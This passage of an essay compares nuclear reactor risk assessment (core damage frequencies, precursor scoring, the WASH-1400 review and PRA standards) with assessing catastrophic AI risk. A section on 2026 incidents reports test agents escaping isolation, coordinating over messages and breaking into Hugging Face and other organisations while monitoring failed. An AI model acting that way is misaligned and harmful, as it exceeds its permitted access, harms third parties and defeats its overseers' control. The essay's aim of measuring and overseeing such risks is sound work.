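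## Comparing the number with operating experience

Adding up the core damage frequencies of all the plants in a country gives the number of core damage accidents to expect per year. The NRC gathered operators' estimates for 61 American reactors, most of them made since 2008. They ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and averaged about 5 in 100,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means about one core damage accident every 200 years. The United States has had commercial reactors for less than 70 years and has already had a core damage accident, at Three Mile Island.

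One accident is weak evidence, though. The NRC puts American experience at one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, a total that seems to run to about 2012. The fleet had 95 reactors in 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so the total should now be about 5,000. If every plant had always had an accident rate of 5 in 100,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22 percent chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island is consistent with the calculations. But that record is also compatible with any rate from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 1,000, and the target of 1 in 10,000 is in the middle of that range.

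### Which accidents count

The world record is longer, but people disagree about what belongs in it. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight core damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), and one each at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). The other three were at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011.

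The industry's own count is lower because it leaves out the French and German cases and treats Fukushima as one accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years. With about 440 reactors running worldwide, total operating experience has probably since passed 20,000 reactor-years.

Part of the disagreement is about what core damage means. The NRC defines it as fuel damage bad enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, about 50 kilograms of the reactor's many tonnes of fuel melted, so an analyst could reasonably leave that accident out. But Raju excludes experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966. Thomas Cochran, whose estimates the NRC reviewed alongside several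 others made after Fukushima, included Fermi 1 and two more early cases and counted 11.

The table shows how these choices affect the rate. Cochran also made a separate estimate for boiling water reactors with the same general types of containment as Fukushima's. Lelieveld and colleagues counted only accidents at the top level of the international severity scale, while Kaiser counted those at the top three levels.

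| Estimate | Accidents counted | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran, similar containments only | Fukushima as three | 16 |
| Cochran, all power reactors | 11 | 7.6 |
| Raju | 8 | 5.2 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 3.9 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | Chernobyl, Fukushima as three | 2.8 |
| NRC, American reactors only | Three Mile Island | 2.6 |
| Kaiser | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima as one | 2 |
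| World Nuclear Association's count | The same three | 1.6 |

Every rate is above the target of 1 in 10,000, but the highest is ten times the lowest. (Lelieveld and colleagues thought their figure too high and lowered it to 2.)

### Whether Fukushima is one accident or three

Raju counts three meltdowns because each reactor adds its own operating years to the total, so each meltdown should count too. He is right for the average number of reactors lost per reactor-year. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are only one piece of evidence about how often such an event happens. The tsunami disabled all but one of the site's 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing each year, independently of the others, 12 of them would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

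The choice greatly affects any test of the record against the target. If every reactor had run at exactly 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, there would be two accidents on average in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of eight or more would be about 0.1 percent, so a count of eight would be strong evidence that the true rate was higher. A count of three would be consistent with the assumed rate, because the chance of three or more would be 32 percent.

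This calculation assumes that accidents are independent, so Fukushima should count once. That leaves six accidents on Raju's list, and the chance of six or more is 1.7 percent. If the two at Saint-Laurent don't count as core damage, four remain, and the chance of four or more is 14 percent. So the world's reactors have probably been less safe on average than the American target, but someone who defines core damage strictly can still doubt it.

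### What statisticians have concluded

Raju draws the boldest conclusion. He starts by treating every accident rate as equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the operating record. Companies hoping to sell reactors to India had published very low core damage frequencies: 7 in 10 million for Areva's EPR, 5 in 10 million for Westinghouse's AP1000, and 1 in 10 million for a Russian design. Even counting Fukushima as a single accident, he puts the chance that the true rate is as low as 1 in 10 million at about 4 in a trillion trillion. He reports that the conclusion also holds if safety has improved exponentially over time or varies between regions.

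His result shows that the world's past reactors were far less safe than manufacturers say new ones are. But neither the EPR nor the AP1000 had started operating by 2012, so accidents at old French and Soviet designs can't directly contradict the figures for them. They do give a reason to doubt that anyone can calculate such low figures reliably, since designers of earlier plants failed to foresee what would cause meltdowns. Raju adds that the industry's efforts to limit its liability for accidents suggest that it doesn't trust the figures either. That is some evidence, but a company might also want a limit because even a very unlikely accident could bankrupt it.

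Kaiser's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 6.2 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. The target is inside that interval, so his data don't establish whether reactors meet it.

Researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich studied a wider set of more than 200 nuclear accidents and allowed for improvements after earlier disasters. They found that accidents had become much rarer, mainly because the industry had reduced the number of moderate-to-large ones. They still estimated that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima was more likely than not to occur once or twice a century, and an accident as costly as Three Mile Island (about $10 billion) every 10 to 20 years. These are worldwide figures for costly accidents, so they can't be compared directly with a core damage frequency. But they suggest that a fall in the total number of accidents may be weak evidence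 about the risk of the worst ones.

### Whether old accidents describe today's plants

The NRC objects to nearly all of this arithmetic because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable and ignores what operators changed after each accident. Calculated core damage frequencies for American boiling water reactors range from 4 in a million to 8 in 100,000, a factor of 20. When a member of the public argued that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio should base its estimate on accidents worldwide, the NRC staff rejected the argument for these reasons. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* adds that most core damage events happened in the industry's early years, many of them at experimental reactors.

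The reply depends on evidence that plants have improved. Studies in the mid-1990s implied an average core damage frequency of about 1 in 10,000, twice the later figure. Visualizing Energy cites a fivefold fall in the United States between 1992 and 2005. No American reactor suffered core damage in those years, so that fall must be in the calculated figures, and using it to defend the calculations is circular. The NRC attributes part of the decline since the 1990s to changes in the models.

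Ma's trend reports are better evidence because they are based on counts of real failures. Between 2013 and 2022, pressurised water reactors had fewer of the disturbances that can start an accident, and emergency generators, pumps and valves mostly became more reliable. One emergency cooling system, found in some boiling water reactors, became less reliable. These trends support the NRC's reply for accidents that start with ordinary breakdowns, but they provide no evidence about the risk from a flood higher than the sea wall.

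The reply also reduces the operating experience a regulator can use to show that its plants are safe, because if accidents at older plants don't describe today's plants, neither do the years without accidents. Someone who starts counting after Three Mile Island has about 4,500 American reactor-years without core damage. By the 3/N rule, that shows only that the rate is below 1 in 1,500, a limit nearly seven times the target. Someone who starts after the changes that followed Fukushima has perhaps 1,000, so the rate could be as high as 30 times the target.

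The NRC concludes that global statistics are too coarse for decisions about a particular plant, but can prompt analysts to look for what their models miss. That seems right, and it has happened before. The Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory analysis of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which happened as the study was being completed. That accident later led analysts to develop detailed fire models.

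### A target that experience could contradict

In 1986, Commissioner Frederick Bernthal wanted the NRC to adopt a goal that the public could compare with events. In separate views attached to the safety goal policy, he proposed that severe core damage accidents in the United States should be expected no more than once in 100 years, on average, and those that also did substantial damage off the site no more than once in 1,000 years.

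For a fleet of about 100 reactors, the first limit equals one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, the figure in the NRC's earlier drafts. Bernthal's version is easier to understand because it covers a whole country over a century. It is also stricter if the industry grows, since with 300 reactors, each would have to be three times safer to keep the national rate the same.

A country could find evidence within a lifetime that it was missing this goal. If the true rate were one accident a century, the chance of two or more accidents within 35 years would be only about 5 percent, so a country that had two in 20 years would have good reason to think its rate was too high. One accident would be weak evidence unless it came within about the first five years, because the goal limits the average rate.

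The United States has had no core damage accident in the 40 years since Bernthal wrote. A fleet exactly at his limit would go 40 years without one 67 percent of the time, and a fleet with three times that accident rate would do so 30 percent of the time. So the record is encouraging but can't show that the goal has been met. The calculations in the mid-1990s studies implied about one accident a century, which is Bernthal's limit, and the later estimates imply one every 200 years.

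### Scoring accidents that nearly happened

Regulators can learn more quickly from precursors, which are events that went part of the way towards a severe accident. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, to estimate the risk from the whole fleet (National Academy of Engineering, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004). For the first report, analysts screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, 2017).

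The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page defines two scores. For a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. In the plant's risk model, they mark whatever failed as failed. They leave the equipment that worked at its usual failure probability, because it could have failed. Otherwise, every event that stopped short of core damage would score zero.

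The hypothetical reactor in the blackout example lost grid power 2 million times and suffered core damage 24 times, so an ordinary loss of grid power there would score 24 in 2 million, or 1.2 in 100,000. If one of its two generators was out for repair, the chance of having neither would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the score would rise by the same factor of 100, to 1.2 in 1,000.

When analysts find broken equipment, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose an inspector finds that one of the hypothetical plant's generators would not have worked at any time in the past 94 days. The chance of losing grid power in that time is 1/20 × 94/365, or 1.3 percent. The fault raised the chance of core damage after such a loss from 1.2 in 100,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. Multiplying 1.3 percent by that increase gives a score of about 1.5 in 100,000.

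On 21 March 2024, a main transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the reactor shut down automatically. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), the fire badly damaged a second transformer, so one set of safety equipment lost grid power and an emergency diesel generator took over. The valves that control the water supply to the steam generators then stopped responding automatically, and the operators had to cut the flow by hand. Meanwhile, the excess water cooled the reactor and lowered its pressure enough to trigger the signal for emergency injection, though the pressure recovered before the pumps injected any water.

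Analysts used Waterford's model to score a shutdown with the second transformer lost, and got 6 in a million. The programme's cut-off for disturbances is 1 in a million or the score for losing the plant's normal means of removing heat without getting them back, whichever is higher. At Waterford the cut-off is 18 in a million, so the event didn't count as a precursor. Four months later, a loss of grid power at a South Texas reactor scored 4 in a million and did count, because the cut-off there is lower. The list of precursors can therefore leave out an event that scored higher than one it includes.

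American plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 after a first look, studied the other 24 and classed nine as precursors, and an inspection added a tenth. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. A fall in the number of precursors is therefore little reassurance if one of those that remain is very serious.

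The scores can't independently confirm a plant's core damage frequency, because they come from the same kind of model. A model that leaves out a path to core damage will give a low score to an event that went halfway along that path. Precursors do replace part of the calculation with observed events, since analysts no longer have to estimate how often the first few failures occur together.

The NRC and the industry also score the same events differently. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that the industry's scores averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten most serious events of 1969 to 1979, and 12.7 percent for ten serious violations since 2000. He concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed in decades and that the NRC should close it or stop using the method.

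The gap has probably narrowed more than Lochbaum suggests. Both sides scored Three Mile Island at 100 percent because the core did melt. If 11.8 percent is a simple average, the other nine events averaged about 2 percent, so the gap shrank from about fiftyfold to eightfold. He also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours cases where the agency's score was high. Even so, an eightfold gap is large when the target is a single number and both expert teams had access to the plant and the same event report.

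### What harmless AI use can show

AI companies have vastly more operating experience to count than reactor operators do, but most of it provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. A request for a recipe doesn't test whether the safeguards would stop someone from building a weapon, just as an uneventful day at a reactor doesn't test the emergency generators.

Checking a safety target against operating experience requires knowing how many people seriously tried to cause harm and how many of them were capable of it. Suppose that in one year a thousand people tried to get help with a biological weapon, ten of them had the skill and equipment to use that help, and none succeeded. The thousand failures would show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 attempts succeed. But the ten capable people are the ones who matter, and their ten failures show only that their chance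 of success is below about 26 percent. A company can't learn how many people were in either group by counting its billions of harmless conversations.

AI developers may not notice every successful misuse of their systems. A reactor operator soon finds out that the fuel has melted, whereas someone developing a weapon would hide the work and might need years to finish it. Jackson and colleagues also note that AI systems can fail in ways that mask the error in their outputs. A convincing wrong answer may therefore go unrecorded, unlike a generator's failure to start.

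### Possible AI precursors in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 look more like precursors. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

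In these cases, the barrier between a test and the outside world failed. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to stop the attack in time. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

To score the incident as the NRC would, an analyst would need to know what else had to go wrong before it became a catastrophe. Suppose the agents would also have had to pursue something much more harmful, reach a system that could cause mass harm, and avoid being stopped in time. An analyst who gives each of these a 1 in 10 chance would score the incident at 1 in 1,000, while one who gives each a 1 in 100 chance would score it at 1 in a million. Neither would have anything like the records of generators and pumps to show which estimate was right. Their scores would differ by a factor of 1,000, which is far more than the difference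 between the NRC's and the industry's.

It isn't obvious how to count the incident either. Like the three reactors at Fukushima, the 700 agents failed for shared reasons, since they were exchanging messages and taking the same test. They count as one event in an estimate of how often a test gets out of control. But an estimate of the chance that a given agent takes part in an attack has to include all 700, the 500 that didn't join, and every agent in other tests.

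A useful score would therefore need information that press releases rarely include. Developers would have to record which safeguards were on, which ones failed, how long each failure lasted and what stopped it. They would also have to report how many similar tests ended without trouble, because four break-ins would be alarming in a thousand tests but much less so in 10 million. Analysts would then need an agreed list of catastrophic outcomes and a model of the remaining barriers that someone other than the developer could dispute.

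Even a good score would go out of date quickly, because a developer may replace the model within weeks of an incident. The lessons of a transformer fire, by contrast, apply to a reactor as long as it keeps the same electrical layout.

### What the reporting laws collect

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, namely death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The exception is a model that, outside a test designed to provoke it, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in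 that hurts nobody might not fit the definition.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice for these developers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify. Signatories should report such breaches within five days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

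Governments should learn about emergencies through these rules, which is the rules' main purpose, but the rules won't supply much data for a precursor programme. Most of the NRC's 165 reports in 2024 were about equipment that had failed without hurting anybody, and most didn't need further review. The NRC needs all of them because it can't tell in advance which small failures will matter. An AI equivalent would have to collect cases in which a filter missed a dangerous request but the model refused it, or an agent left its permitted area and a second control caught it.

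Developers would also have to report how much their systems are used, as plants log generator starts. None of the three laws requires a count of the tasks that a system completed safely. Without one, a rise in reported incidents could mean that the systems had become more dangerous, people were using them more, or companies had become better at reporting.

### Checking a forecast of something that must not happen

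Only a run of catastrophes could fully validate a model of how often they happen, and people build such models to prevent them. Preventive action also makes a forecast harder to judge. Suppose an analyst predicts one AI-assisted attack every 20 years, the developer adds safeguards, and 20 years pass without an attack. The safeguards may have worked, the forecast may have been too high, or the lack of attacks may have been luck. If attacks occurred at exactly the predicted rate, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years.

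Analysts can check some of the work at the level of whole systems, between the parts and the total. For reactors, they compared the calculated reliability of safety systems, such as the emergency power supply, with how often the systems had worked in practice. The NRC reports that the two agreed reasonably well for four of the five types of system, with too little data to judge the fifth. This tests more of the model than checking one pump does, because it includes how the parts depend on one another.

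Some AI harms are common enough for a similar check. Ransomware attacks on smaller firms, for example, are frequent enough for insurers and police to count, so a cyber risk model's prediction of a large rise in successful attacks could be checked within a year or two. But changes in payment rules or police action also affect the total, and victims don't report every case. Even if the model's prediction were accurate, that would be weak evidence that the same method works for biological attacks, which involve different attackers, steps and experts.

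Researchers can also check old estimates against later records. The NRC found that early PRAs, which relied on expert judgement for the frequency of some initiating events, used higher frequencies than later records justified. Nobody could check a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way, but researchers could check the same experts' forecasts of smaller events that happen sooner. The trial with novices in a laboratory did this for biology, and the virologists' poor forecasts of success rates showed that expert forecasts can be wrong.

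Comparing estimates from separate teams can expose errors, as it did with the NRC and the industry. When two estimates differ by a factor of eight, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, particularly if the teams used the same benchmark scores or asked the same language model for estimates. Updating a Bayesian network with new incidents improves its inputs but doesn't show that the network includes every important path.

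Precursors offer the most direct test for AI, because developers could forecast how often they will happen. Suppose a company claims that its agents will leave their permitted area in no more than 1 in 10,000 test runs, and an outside auditor counts the cases over the next 100,000 runs. The company should expect about ten at most. If there are 40, its forecast is wrong, and so is any estimate of catastrophe that depends on it. If there are eight, the forecast has passed a fair test, but the auditor still wouldn't know how often an escape would lead to mass harm.

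## Reviewing the assessment against a standard

Experience can seldom show that the total risk estimate for a reactor or an AI system is wrong, so trust in the number depends mostly on whether outsiders can check the calculation and find its mistakes. American regulators took almost thirty years to make that possible for reactors, starting from a study that its reviewers could hardly follow.

### The Reactor Safety Study

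In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate of the damage a worst-case reactor accident could do. It had no method for calculating how likely such an accident was. An update in 1965 gave higher damage figures because reactors had grown. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, describes how the commission tried to put the update in context with probabilities. A contractor put the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident somewhere between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. At the lower end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first accident. The commission didn't believe these figures and decided not to publish the update.

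In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it. The commission refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. He and a team of more than 50 built event trees and fault trees for two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom. The NRC took over regulation from the commission in January 1975 and published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) that October. The study estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

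Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. In July 1977, the agency appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They held a wide range of views on nuclear safety and included Walter Loewenstein of EPRI, the industry's research institute, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees and recommended that the NRC use them more. They had much less confidence in the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities. They couldn't tell whether these were too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions and no way to weigh them. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the crew had done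 in the Browns Ferry fire, and it often used the cautious values that regulators prefer. Both made the estimates too high. It also treated common-cause failures inadequately and may have left out accident sequences, which made them too low. If the cautious choices made an estimate two to ten times too high, and the omissions made it two to ten times too low, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to five times it.

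The reviewers were sure, though, that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The data was often thin, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the team's statistical methods were wrong. But the reviewers couldn't say how much wider the bounds should have been.

They also called the study "inscrutable", because a reader could hardly follow one calculation from its inputs to its result. That made peer review very difficult, and they thought peer review was the best guarantee of credibility for such complicated work. Rasmussen's team had invited comments on a draft in 1974, but in some cases ignored or evaded good criticism.

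In a footnote, von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were far rarer than the operating record had already established. American plants had by then run for fewer than 500 reactor-years. By the 3/N rule, 500 reactor-years without a melt would show at best that the melt rate is below about one in 170 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was more than 100 times lower.

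### How the NRC and the industry responded

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement in which the Commission accepted the review's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The agency's 1975 press release had praised the study and put the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in an accident there at one in five billion. The Commission now withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study and to attach it to any copies handed out later. It also supported wider use of PRA in its decisions, which was consistent with rejecting the estimate, since a sound method can produce a bad number if its inputs are bad.

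The industry thought the study overstated the risk. A contractor compared the Lewis review with earlier critiques by EPRI and concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. If the study's figure was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the most likely rate would be one in 240,000 and the worst case about one in 5,000. The contractor agreed that the error bars were too narrow, and estimated that they were too narrow by a factor of 13.

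The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks after the NRC's statement. At the industry's most likely figure of one core melt in 240,000 reactor-years, the chance of any core melt in 500 reactor-years would have been about 0.2 percent. At the study's figure it would have been 2.5 percent, and at one in 5,000 about 10 percent. The accident makes the industry's figure hard to believe, though one accident can't settle the question and Three Mile Island had a different design from the two plants in the study.

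### Similar plants with different numbers

In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to examine it for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and all of them chose to do a PRA. They submitted the results in the early 1990s, before the NRC had adopted any standard for what a PRA must contain. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the results for pairs of similar plants to show the effect of having no standard.

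Builders used the same blueprints and materials for the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri and the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. In Callaway's risk study, the most likely cause of core damage was a burst pipe flooding a room full of electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room with the same kind of equipment, but its owner calculated that a flood there was one-tenth as likely to damage the core. For a break in a small cooling pipe, the two plants' estimates differed by a factor of 20.

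The Tennessee Valley Authority first calculated a core damage frequency of 33 in 100,000 per reactor-year for its Watts Bar plant. That was nearly nine times its figure for Sequoyah, a similar plant, and more than three times the target of 10 in 100,000. A recalculation lowered the Watts Bar figure to 8 in 100,000, just inside the target. Lochbaum suggested that the owner had adjusted the inputs until the answer was acceptable. That may be unfair, because first calculations often contain crude assumptions that better analysis removes. But without a standard, an outsider couldn't easily tell which explanation was right.

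His comparison of two neighbouring plants in New York is weaker. The estimate for Indian Point 3 was 27 percent higher than the one for Indian Point 2, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, and the owner of Indian Point 3 explained that the two studies had used different methods.

According to the NRC's summary, the owners' studies defined core damage in different ways, some by the water level in the reactor vessel and others by the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. The same accident could therefore count as core damage in one study but not in another.

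Lochbaum also argued that the studies shared assumptions that made all their risk estimates too low. They assumed that plants had no design errors, although NRC staff had recorded 3,540 in the ten years to 1994, almost one a day. At a meeting in January 1999, the NRC's head of research, Ashok Thadani, conceded that risk assessments didn't deal with design failures and called this a recognised weakness. He explained that a plant either has a design error or doesn't, so analysts can't treat the error as a random event and give it a probability. This doesn't fully explain the omission, because a program also either has a fault or doesn't, and engineers still give software a failure probability.

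The assumption about human error is harder to judge. In the plant studies, human error accounted for 5 to 8 percent of the risk. When researchers in Idaho analysed 20 real events, they attributed an average of more than 90 percent of each event's importance to human performance. Events serious enough to analyse probably over-represent human error, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. But the researchers also found that most of the important kinds of mistake were missing from the plant studies.

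Lochbaum's best evidence concerned a backup shutdown system in boiling water reactors. One owner put its chance of failing at one in 16,666. Lochbaum calculated that if this held for all 35 American reactors of this type, routine testing would turn up one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC records found three reports, less than two years apart, of the whole system being out of service. One came from a plant that was already closing down, where a severed pipe had disabled the system for at least 13 years. Under NRC rules, a system can count as inoperable when it might still have worked, so these aren't necessarily three failures, but they are hard to reconcile with a failure chance of one in 16,666.

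### The standard and the peer reviewers

The missing standard troubled others too. In March 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the NRC that it needed standards for the scope and detail of risk assessments. In 2000 the commissioners asked their staff how to ensure quality until engineering societies had finished writing them. The main steps took decades:

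| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1975 | NRC publishes the Reactor Safety Study |
| 1978 | Lewis and colleagues review it |
| 1988 | NRC asks every owner to examine its plant |
| 2002 | American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issues a standard for accidents that start inside a plant at full power, except fires |
| 2003 | American Nuclear Society (ANS) issues a standard for external events |
| 2004 | NRC issues Regulatory Guide 1.200 for trial use |
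| 2009 | The two societies issue a joint standard covering internal and external hazards at full power |
| 2020 | NRC revises the guide to cover newly developed methods |

The current version of the guide, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), describes the review process. The engineering societies set minimum requirements for each part of a PRA, and the NRC endorses them with listed exceptions. Qualified reviewers compare a plant's PRA with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses, following an industry procedure that the NRC has also endorsed. When the owner uses the PRA to support a request, NRC staff can concentrate on the weaknesses and key assumptions without reviewing the whole model in depth.

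The NRC's instructions to its staff, *Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2006), describe what reviewers check. The model must match the current plant, including recent changes to equipment and procedures. It must correctly show how systems depend on one another and on operators' actions. Each probability must fit the event it describes. For example, an analyst can't use the probability that a generator fails to start as the probability that it fails during an eight-hour run.

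Staff may also audit a PRA themselves. Their reasons can include:

- an accident sequence that matters much more at this plant than at similar ones, with no difference in design to explain it
- an implausible result, such as a core damage frequency that falls when the crew takes equipment out of service
- a total that differs greatly from the owner's earlier submission without a good explanation
- doubts about how the owner dealt with the peer reviewers' findings

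These rules largely resolve Lochbaum's complaint about inconsistency. The flood at Callaway would now be a reason for an audit, and so would the fourfold drop at Watts Bar, unless the owner could explain it. Lochbaum later acknowledged that risk models had become more sophisticated and that the NRC had issued much more guidance, though he still found large gaps between the industry's scores and the agency's.

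Reviewers also test how much the result depends on uncertain choices. In the blackout example, the steam-driven pump ran for four hours on batteries, and core damage occurred 24 times in 40 million reactor-years. Another analyst might expect the batteries to last eight hours. Only one outage in 20 lasts that long, so core damage would occur about 15 times, or 40 percent less often. A reviewer can look up the battery's rating, ask whether anyone has tested it under a realistic load, and check whether the owner's conclusion still holds with the shorter time.

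An assessment can pass the review and still give the wrong number. Two analysts can make different assumptions and both meet the standard. In 2006 most PRAs still left out some kinds of accident or some operating states, and NRC staff had to make allowances for that. The industry's own organisations ran the peer reviews. The public saw less than the reviewers did. Lochbaum found in 2000 that few owners had sent the NRC their updated studies.

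Reviewers also struggled with methods the standard didn't cover. In NRC's *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* (2020), staff told the advisory committee that the 2009 standard had no requirements for newly developed methods. This had slowed their review of fire protection applications and made them less confident that peer reviewers could judge new methods adequately. The 2020 revision was meant to fix this. Almost every method in AI risk modelling is newly developed.

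### What a reviewer of AI risk models would compare them with

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't set out what a risk model has to contain to qualify, so a reviewer has no list of requirements like the one for reactors. The most complete published examples are SaferAI's cyber models, built by Murray and colleagues. A developer could arguably meet the duty with a model like these, even though Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

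A detailed standard might be premature, though. The engineers who wrote the reactor standard could draw on a PRA for every plant in the country and years of argument about which practices worked. AI has only a few published risk models, and rules based on them could turn their mistakes into requirements. Regulators could still require developers to publish their scenarios, sources and assumptions, so that others could follow each calculation. Developers could already meet this requirement, which WASH-1400 would have failed.

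Developers have published mostly safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

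| Area | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Analysing and evaluating risks, the area closest to a numerical target, has the lowest ceiling. None of the companies states what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only for misuse. No company publishes probabilities for its risk models or sets a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

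Without those figures, a reviewer can check whether a company has kept its promises but can't check a calculation. Even the promises can be hard to check. Stelling and colleagues found that many companies qualify important steps, such as pausing development, with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that some commitments weakened over time without a clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

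These scores need caution because they rate what a document promises, so a careful company that publishes little would score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. SaferAI, which did the marking, had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Marking involves judgement too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while another project, AI Lab Watch, used a broader set of evidence and gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026. However, Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks, which makes the assessment easy to check.

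### Outside review of AI developers

Outside bodies have examined several frontier systems, as AISI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra without its hacking protections and METR did after the break-in at Hugging Face. This work supplies and checks inputs to an assessment, but a reactor peer reviewer also examines how the analysts combined the inputs into a result.

AI's nearest equivalent so far may be METR's October 2025 review of a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low. METR broadly agreed. The review was progress because an outside organisation examined the reasoning as well as the model, but nobody can compare "very low" with a numerical target.

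Few companies committed to outside reviews in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outsiders to verify their security against theft. Only OpenAI and G42 described one for safeguards against misuse, and both left it to their own discretion. All 12 companies scored zero on the criterion of committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

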